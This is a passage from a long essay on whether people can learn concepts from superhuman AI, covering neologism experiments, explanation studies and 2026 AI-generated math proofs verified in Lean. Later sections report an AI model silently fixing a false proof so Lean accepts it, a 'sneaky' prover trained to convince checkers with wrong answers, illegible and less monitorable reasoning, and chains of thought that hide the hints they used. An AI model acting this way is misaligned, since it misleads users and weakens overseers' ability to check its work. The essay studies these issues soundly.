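over the training examples, where *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen response, *y_r* the rejected one, and L a loss that falls as the model comes to prefer *y_c*. The word ends up with whatever meaning best separates the two kinds of response. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

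They made three new words for Gemma, Google's language model. Two of them convey a human concept to the model. The first replaces "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 400 and 600 words". Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions when the request used "ensure", but it met them much more often when the request used the new word.

The second word is a request for varied answers. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote its training examples, giving a series of different answers to each question. To test the word, the team had Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the word, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and raised that chance sharply.

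The third word is meant to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the team trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so it means "good" by Gemma's standard. The team then requested 50 "extremely good" answers and 50 "extremely not good" ones, using the new word for "good". Gemma scored the first group 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second 3.2. For a tiramisu recipe, the "extremely good" request produced an effusive answer, and the "extremely not good" request produced a refusal on safety grounds.

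People can learn something from this about how Gemma scores answers, for instance that it gives refusals low scores. But they learn it by reading the answers, and could have learned it from the scores without a new word. Like the other two experiments, this one measures only Gemma's behaviour. To test whether the word had taught people anything, the team would have needed to show them examples of its use and then ask which of two new answers Gemma would score higher.

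### Asking the model what its word means

A model might also be able to explain a new word in ordinary language. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a newer version of Gemma new words for seven simple concepts, then asked it to describe the words. It described the word for wrong answers as marked by "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training examples contained only answers, not descriptions.

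Such a description could be made up, so the team put it in the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the answers changed in the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. They tested single-word synonyms generated by Gemma and longer descriptions. For the descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to condense the replies into one instruction.

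The table shows how far each method moved Gemma from its usual answers (0%) to the training examples (100%):

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
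| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words. But a high score doesn't mean a description is accurate. The one for wrong answers scored 127%, and it included instructions for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters. A reader would probably expect gibberish rather than mistakes.

In an informal trial, Gemma generated *lack* as a synonym for a word that Hewitt and colleagues had trained on single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms, because people don't use *lack* to mean "brief". Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description works on a model, so a description could pass and still teach people nothing.

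The researchers could tell that *lack* was odd because they had chosen the concept themselves. If only the machine had the concept, nobody would know the right answer, and a strange description could be either a mistake or the best available translation. To find out, researchers would have to give the description to people and see whether they could then recognise new examples of the concept.

The new words also work only in prompts, because the team doesn't yet let Gemma use them in its answers. People therefore can't learn these words from Gemma the way they learn most words, by hearing others use them.

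### Are new words necessary?

Hewitt and colleagues argue in their first paper that long descriptions are hard to reuse or combine. They are answering the objection that people already have all the words they need. On that view, people often extend their knowledge by combining existing words into a longer description, so researchers could concentrate on translating machine concepts into ordinary language. But someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

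The follow-up experiments give the objection some support, because long descriptions controlled Gemma almost as well as new words did. But most of the seven concepts take only a few words to express in English, so descriptions of them are unlikely to become cumbersome.

The follow-up paper also tested whether new words can be combined. The team trained three words together, one each for answers that are short, that contain more numbers, and that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. They compared the words with prompts containing five examples of the wanted combination, scoring both from 0 to 1. For all three concepts at once, the words scored 0.48 and the examples 0.39. For short answers with more numbers, the examples did slightly better, 0.57 to 0.55. The words had their largest advantage on the "probable" concept alone, where they scored 0.67 and the examples 0.28.

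So new words seem most useful for concepts that are hard to pick up from a few examples. This doesn't answer the objection, though, because the team didn't compare combinations of the new words with combinations of long descriptions. The training data also included requests for the same combinations, so Gemma didn't have to work out how the words fit together.

A short name is most useful to people once they understand the concept and want to discuss it or build on it. Until then they need a lesson, and experiments on human learners suggest that the lesson's length matters a great deal.

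### Michie's test for a machine teacher

Donald Michie, who proposed the human window, suggested in 1988 that a machine's explanations should be judged by their effect on the person learning from them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three grades of machine learning. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches this knowledge to a person, who must then perform better than people who studied only the data. The study of four grandmasters had no such comparison group.

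The same review credits Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, in 2018. They used inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit logical rules from examples. Students with a background in logic saw examples from an invented branch of chemistry, and only one of 22 worked out the rule behind them. The other 21 then averaged 1.8 correct answers on a seven-question test, and 5.2 on a similar test after reading the machine's rules. Another group, which saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.3, so practice can't explain most of the improvement.

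But the students already had the concept. The chemical rule had the same structure as "grandparent", with unfamiliar names in place of the family relations. The experiment shows that people may easily follow a rule they couldn't find in a set of examples, as with the winning strategy in Nim. It doesn't show that a machine can teach them a concept unlike any they have.

### When a correct explanation does harm

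An explanation can also leave people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources to make players less likely to rely on past experience. A program learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. Its rule for two-move wins is to make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs, so the player can win with the other.

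The main comparison included 58 people recruited online. Half saw explanations based on the program's rules while they practised, and the other half saw only which moves were right. The explanations helped with two-move wins (p = 0.028) and made no clear difference to one-move wins. On three-move wins, the people who saw explanations did worse after the lesson than before it (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this with a *cognitive window*. An explanation helps only if it has few enough rules for a person to learn and applying them takes less effort than solving the problem directly. The explanation for three-move wins has too many rules for a person to learn, and the one for one-move wins takes more effort than it saves because a player can simply look for the winning move.

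They treat learning as a search through possible sets of rules, and estimate the number of sets as

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n),

where *n* is the number of rules, *m* the number of templates a rule can follow, *p* the number of basic relations it can mention, and *j* the most conditions it can have. In this game *m* is 4 and *p* and *j* are both 2, which gives 32ⁿ. Judging by what participants wrote about their strategies, the people recruited online could handle about two rules (1,024 possible sets) and a group of students about four (roughly a million). The three-move strategy takes seven rules, or more than 34 billion possible sets.

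The evidence for these limits is weak because Ai and colleagues inferred them from the same participants whose results the limits are meant to explain. Their three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, and only nine students remained in the analysis of the student group. But if the harm is real, a machine doesn't have to be superhuman to cause it. The program's rules were correct and fully explicit, and children learn to play the game well.

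More readable explanations aren't necessarily better lessons. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test rules out about half of the remaining suspect parts, whatever its result. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned by themselves, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. All of them then chose tests to find faulty circuit parts, blocked water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

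Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference in any of the three tasks. Yet language models acting as judges had rated the model-written explanations as more accessible and educational than the templates that earlier studies had used to teach people successfully.

The short expert explanations did seem to help on circuits among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, while the model-written ones didn't. The team thinks the experts' explanations worked better because they were brief and kept to the main decision rule. This finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, and newer language models may write better lessons. The result is still a reason to distrust plug-in evaluation as a guide to human learning, because plug-in evaluation also relies on a model's response to an explanation.

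### Learning what lies just beyond reach

A lesson also has to start close to what the learner already knows. Hewitt and colleagues call this *proximity*, after Vygotsky's zone of tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The cognitive window is an attempt to measure something similar.

If machines keep improving while people stay where they are, the newest machine concepts will lie outside more and more people's zones, and eventually outside everyone's. But a person's zone moves as they learn. *Prophylaxis*, the chess term for preventing an opponent's plans, means little to a beginner but is an ordinary idea to a player who has spent years watching plans succeed and fail.

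A teacher can use this by ordering the lessons. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) points out that reusing learned concepts makes the next rule shorter and leaves fewer possibilities to search. This approach has helped people rediscover merge sort, which sorts a list by merging shorter sorted lists.

But the steps have to be small. In the island game, two of the three-move strategy's seven rules make up the two-move strategy. By the formula above, a player who already knew those two rules and could use them as a third basic relation would still face about 14.7 billion possible sets for the other five. This may be why the three-move explanations failed even though the same lesson covered two-move wins.

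Proximity therefore limits how fast people can follow a machine, and some concepts may be impossible to reach in small steps. People will probably fall further behind overall, since AlphaZero took only hours to surpass the strongest chess program, while a grandmaster trains for years. They could still keep learning the machine concepts nearest to what they know, and for a teacher, finding the nearest useful concept matters more than the size of M−H.

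### A machine strategy passed down five generations

A machine concept becomes part of human knowledge only if the people who learn it can pass it on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people recruited online. Participants moved through networks of 12 nodes joined by 30 one-way links, and each link they followed changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. They had ten moves and at first saw only the links leading out of their starting node.

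Most people take the best reward on offer at each step, which earns at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A better strategy accepts three losses of 50 to reach a part of the network where every move can earn 400. It can earn up to

(7 × 400) − (3 × 50) = 2,650.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations contained only people. In the other half, the first generation had five people and three machine players, and the later generations were all human. The machine players had found the better strategy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

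From the second generation on, each person chose one of five players from the previous generation to learn from. They could see the players' average scores but not which players were machines. They watched the chosen player solve four networks, copied the moves, and tried each network themselves. They then solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. No player saw the same network twice as a new problem, so memorising a path did not help.

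None of the 195 people in the first generations found the better strategy. In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 eventually did, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose a machine to learn from. People in nine of the 15 mixed populations were still using the strategy in the last generation, and the other six populations had lost it.

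In the generation that learned directly from machines, the mixed populations scored about 405 points more per network than the human-only ones. Three generations later, the lead had shrunk to 229 points as the knowledge faded, but people who had never seen a machine play still benefited from it.

When asked how they played, between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations described the strategy of accepting losses. The next generation didn't see these descriptions, so people had learned the strategy, and not just a sequence of moves, from demonstrations alone.

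Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last among people. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, they must be able to learn it and pass it on, and its advantage must be easy to see. In a computer simulation, machine players made a lasting difference when learners copied the most successful player they could see, but not when learners chose at random whom to copy.

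The team had to design the task to meet these conditions. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help, and they couldn't learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some machine discoveries and keep passing them on, but not how common such discoveries are. The strategy was also a familiar idea, since people accept a loss for a later gain when they pay for training to get a better job. Like many of AlphaZero's sacrifices, it applied new reasoning to knowledge people already had.

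### Why AlphaGo's ideas spread and AlphaFold's haven't

Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaGo, whose ideas have changed how professionals play Go, with AlphaFold, whose discoveries haven't yet given people new intuitions about proteins. They class AlphaFold as an "unlearnable and unpreservable machine discovery". "Unlearnable" is too strong, because they didn't test whether anybody could learn from AlphaFold, and by writing "yet" they allow that people might.

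The difference may depend more on what people gain by learning. Go professionals compete without computers, so learning from one gives a player an advantage. A biologist who needs a protein's structure can run AlphaFold, so learning to predict it unaided brings little benefit.

The two systems also give learners different material. A Go record, like the demonstrations in the network experiment, contains every move, so a learner can try to predict each one before looking. AlphaFold outputs a finished structure, which contains much less information about how to get from the sequence to the shape.

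Michie's criterion suggests a fairer test. Researchers could pay biologists to choose between two candidate shapes for a protein, using only its sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Beforehand, one group would study AlphaFold's predictions for many other proteins, including how the predictions change when some related sequences are left out. A second group would spend the same time studying structures determined in laboratories. If the first group chose correctly more often, they would have learned something from AlphaFold that the second group had not learned from the laboratory data alone.

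## Does the gap widen when the superhuman system can explain itself in language?

AlphaGo and AlphaFold can't answer questions. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are language models, so a user can ask one for its reasons, question a step that makes no sense, and ask for a simpler explanation. If the communication gap existed only because AlphaGo and AlphaFold can't answer questions, language models would close it.

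Mathematics is a good test. Language models now produce claimed solutions to problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, written as papers in English. A computer can check many of the proofs step by step, so researchers can judge whether a proof is correct separately from whether anyone understands it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On average, each result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims special cases of 27% of the 372 problems and full solutions to another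 63%, which is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

One of the most admired results is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width, and the model's 199-page paper rules out every zero with real part above 7/8. If such proofs hold, the model is probably superhuman at solving open problems, because no mathematician has solved them at anything like this rate.

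Many mathematicians were amazed by the results but unhappy with how the papers were written. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton writes that the quality of the write-ups seems to vary wildly, and he expects checking and digesting those in his area to take months. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

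OpenAI soon withdrew three papers over a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider that normal at the frontier of mathematics. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), none of the three had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

In Lean, a statement corresponds to a type of data and a proof to a program that produces data of that type. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone can write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, then supply *a* + *b* as the number whose double is the sum. Lean confirms that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) and accepts the proof. It would reject a proof of a hundred thousand steps if one step failed to follow.

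Mathematicians wanted such a check long before AI wrote proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof took hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees couldn't certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

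By early October, OpenAI had formalised 300 of its main results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) compares that with the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, a ratio of about 42%. For those 300 results, Lean makes it almost certain that the formal statement is true, but it can't show that the statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the release. The risk of a mismatch is small for the zeta result, whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition in Lean's standard mathematical library. A statement that depends on many new definitions leaves more room for mistakes.

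Lean accepting a proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's Astra model a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The false proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, whereas the original expression gives 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it could conclude that the false proof was sound.

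This happens because the model revises its Lean code, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts the code. Nothing in that loop rewards the model for keeping the original reasoning, and if that reasoning is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's most famous proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down after starting from a smooth flow. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The matching Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. The paper and the Lean code also use different inequalities and arguments to bound the effect of pressure.

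They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is awkward for readers because the paper they can read contains arguments that Lean never checked, and Lean's check covers only code written for a computer.

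Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop, and which no algorithm can solve. Their theorem covers every possible text, but mathematicians need to translate only particular papers. The team successfully compared two passages with Astra's help. Astra took about three minutes to point out each discrepancy, though checking by hand was slow and delicate.

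Some later claims give outsiders even less to check. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had finished the Lean version ten days earlier. But OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

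In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The announcement doesn't settle whether the proof is correct. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on his blog, the mathematician Frank Calegari called the news amazing and expected mathematicians to work out the proof together. He tells his students that the goal is understanding, which they won't achieve by pressing a button.

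### Reading the Unique Games proof

The October results include a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation. One problem it covers is Max Cut, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two group so that as many links as possible run between them. Nobody has a fast method that always finds the best division, but one fast method always gets at least 87.8% as many links between the groups as the best division does. The conjecture implies that doing even slightly better in every case is as hard as finding the best division.

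The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, was as ready as anyone to learn from the proof, since she had worked towards proving this conjecture for as long as he had known her.

She told him it read like something "written by someone who's on psychedelics". The paper cited earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results, and many of the citations were irrelevant. She thought the paper was impossible to read without an AI's help. The proof centred on a "completely new bizarre code", which she also called "alien craziness". The code encodes possible solutions so that a quick random test can detect bad ones, and it differs from two codes that specialists already use.

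Much of this is bad writing, which may have nothing to do with how capable the model is. Training a model to solve problems does little to teach it what a specialist needs to be told. People can also fix the writing. OpenAI's staff edited the zeta paper for readability, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about an earlier set of results, says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts.

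The new code, by contrast, is one of the best candidates in any field for a concept in M−H, the region of the diagram for concepts that only machines have, because it is a reusable construction that helps solve a task and no human had thought of it. But it may not stay there. Within hours, Moshkovitz could describe it as a recursive construction and compare it with the codes she knew. She also suspected that another proof might exist, using a more natural code. If she is right, the theorem doesn't require a code this strange, and the model just happened to use one. People can often follow a solution they couldn't find themselves, and a few days of reading is too little to tell whether this is one of those cases.

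Other specialists recognised the ideas they saw. In the collection by Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which is to replace a manifold, a space that looks flat at close range, with an object from ergodic theory. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in another. The trick and both papers turned up in the solutions to two very different problems on OpenAI's list. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", and he could see where they came from, since they applied new reasoning to old knowledge. Leech and colleagues give a similar account of the zeta paper, which by its own description makes two existing methods compatible.

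A language model learns from human papers, so it is likely to build on human ideas more often than AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess. That should make its discoveries easier to teach. Nobody has counted how many of the 372 solutions resemble Sauer's case and how many resemble Moshkovitz's, so the release can't yet show whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. A computer scientist can now assume the Unique Games Conjecture and derive consequences from it, relying on Lean's verification. But proofs also supply methods. Aaronson expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. In an October lecture reported by The Indian Express, Terence Tao called solving problems only a means to broader ends. A proven theorem is much less useful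 for those ends if people don't understand its proof.

### Does training for right answers make reasoning harder to read?

OpenAI researchers had seen the trade-off between solving problems and explaining them on a much smaller scale, in grade-school word problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to reach correct answers, and its solutions became harder to follow. People checking them under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

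The team then trained the model, called the prover, against a weaker model, the verifier, which read each solution and estimated whether it was correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. The verifier learned from both kinds of solution, and the training repeated in rounds.

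The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check, even though no people took part in the training. The prover also got better at solving the problems, but it remained less accurate than a model trained on correct answers alone, a shortfall the researchers call a *legibility tax*. People got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, because it had also practiced being convincing.

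The solutions were hard to read because the reward took no account of the reader. The problems were so easy that alien concepts can't have been the cause. The October manuscripts fit this explanation. The model was working on problems people couldn't solve, but much of what made the manuscripts hard to read was still bad exposition.

Many later models write out long reasoning before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error, mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to follow. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, which is another small legibility tax.

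*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models. Most of them, with the exception of Anthropic's Claude models, produced stretches of reasoning that neither people nor other AI systems could follow, and then gave readable answers. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions. When Jose made the models answer from the legible parts alone, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to have helped the models reach their answers. But when he sampled several attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were no more likely to be right.

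In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable.

The evidence on reasoning text therefore leans towards a widening gap, at least where developers don't train against it. But this evidence is more about how models write than about which concepts they use. A mathematician's private notes may be unreadable to a colleague who knows every idea in them. Developers can also recover some legibility by giving up some performance, as Kirchner's team and DeepSeek did, but a company competing on benchmark scores has a reason not to.

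### Carter's legibility problem

Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, expects the trouble to spread from chess and mathematics to all of science. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter (2026) describes a risk that AI-generated knowledge becomes incompatible with human understanding. He argues that AI scientists would have no intrinsic reason to keep to human categories, and that when they form their own research communities, their concepts may change faster than people can track. Human scientists would then spend their time working out what AI had discovered instead of making discoveries themselves. Carter draws on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which a field replaces its basic concepts, and thinks AI could compress a change that used to take generations into months.

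Carter's argument depends on legibility mattering in practice, and he claims that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. His own example counts against this, because doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades and nobody fully understands how it works. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. But people can deploy a discovery they can't interpret if they can test it. A clinical trial tests whether a drug works, and it would do that equally well for a drug whose designer had concepts no person shares. Biologists likewise use AlphaFold's structures without being able to read the network.

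The argument from AI communities also has little support so far. Carter cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some agents stopped using English, but he admits that it is nowhere near science. And a new language needn't express new concepts, just as a Dutch chemistry textbook can contain the same chemistry as an English one.

Carter is more convincing about discoveries getting lost in more output than any institution can read. The October release came close to this within a week. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* mentions a rival effort on Yang–Mills theory whose human leaders say they have an existence proof in four dimensions, which runs to tens of thousands of unchecked pages. Even if every sentence in such a document used familiar terms, there would be too few readers to make sense of the whole.

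Mathematicians knew which of OpenAI's results to read first because people had posed the problems and argued for years about their importance. Carter worries about systems that choose their own questions. If a model produced 372 theorems about objects it had defined itself, Lean could verify them all, but nobody would know which were worth a year of a specialist's time. The October release provides no evidence about such systems.

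Carter proposes a "translation layer", software that would make AI findings legible to people, along with new places to store and question those findings. Translation is already a problem in mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues point out that if OpenAI's Lean proof were translated back into English, a person would then have to check that the English matched the Lean code, which is the original problem in reverse. Carter's layer would face a harder version of this problem, since most sciences have no formal language like Lean on either side of the translation.

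### Can a model teach its users?

Kim, Hewitt and their colleagues are more hopeful. They propose that models teach people what the models have learned, an approach they call *agentic interpretability*. Over a long conversation, the model would learn what its user already understands and choose its explanations accordingly, as a good tutor does. The user would come to understand the model better. The approach's success would depend on what the user had learned, which is close to Donald Michie's test for a machine teacher.

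Moshkovitz tried something like this on the first night, when she asked Astra for reasonable completeness and soundness claims for one component of the proof. Completeness means that good solutions usually pass the test, and soundness means that if there are no good solutions, anything offered usually fails it. The paper never put these claims together, so Astra assembled them from passages throughout it. This is an advantage over AlphaGo, which could not answer questions about move 37. Go professionals had to infer the reasons for it from the move itself.

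But she knew what to ask for, and a newcomer to the field wouldn't have known that the claims were missing. The circuit-fault experiment is another reason for caution, because people gained no clear benefit from explanations written by language models, though those models were weaker than today's. Nobody has yet run the same kind of experiment with the October proofs. Researchers could give graduate students a week with either the paper alone or the paper and a model to question, then have them adapt the argument to a new problem.

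Another difficulty is that the system explaining a result may not be the one that discovered it. OpenAI's internal model wrote the manuscripts, but outsiders had to question other models about them. When Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about the release, it described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". Lee doesn't say which result, or whether Lean had checked it. The older model may have caught a mistake, or it may have dismissed a correct proof it couldn't understand, and a student relying on its advice would have no way of knowing which.

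### Fluent explanations and faithful ones

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, a good explanation could be either a sound argument for the answer or a true account of how the model reached it. For a theorem, a sound argument is usually enough. If Astra explains a lemma with a correct argument that the prover never used, the student still learns why the lemma holds.

Models can give the first kind of explanation while failing at the second. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

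That answer is a fine lesson in addition but a very poor way to learn what the model knows. The model had combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit, which is unusual, but it described the standard textbook method instead. Language models learn to explain things from human writing, so they may give a familiar explanation even when their own method is unfamiliar. The better a model is at human explanations, the harder this is to notice. The researchers found the real method by inspecting the network's activations.

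A model's written reasoning also may not reveal how it reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer, with no mention of the hint it came from.

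Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives up completeness in exchange for interaction, and that it suits cooperative models better than ones that might deceive their users. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had no evident reason to deceive anyone about how it added numbers. A cooperative model can describe itself wrongly because it lacks access to its own workings, and a pupil can't correct for that by asking more questions.

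An unfaithful explanation matters less when people can check the answer by other means. A mathematician who gets one for a proof can still test each step, or ask for the proof in Lean so that a computer can check it. A doctor has no comparable way to check a model's recommendation for one patient. If the model gives standard medical reasons but produced the recommendation for other reasons, the doctor may approve it without realizing that the real explanation is missing. AlphaGo's users knew they were missing an explanation because it didn't give one.
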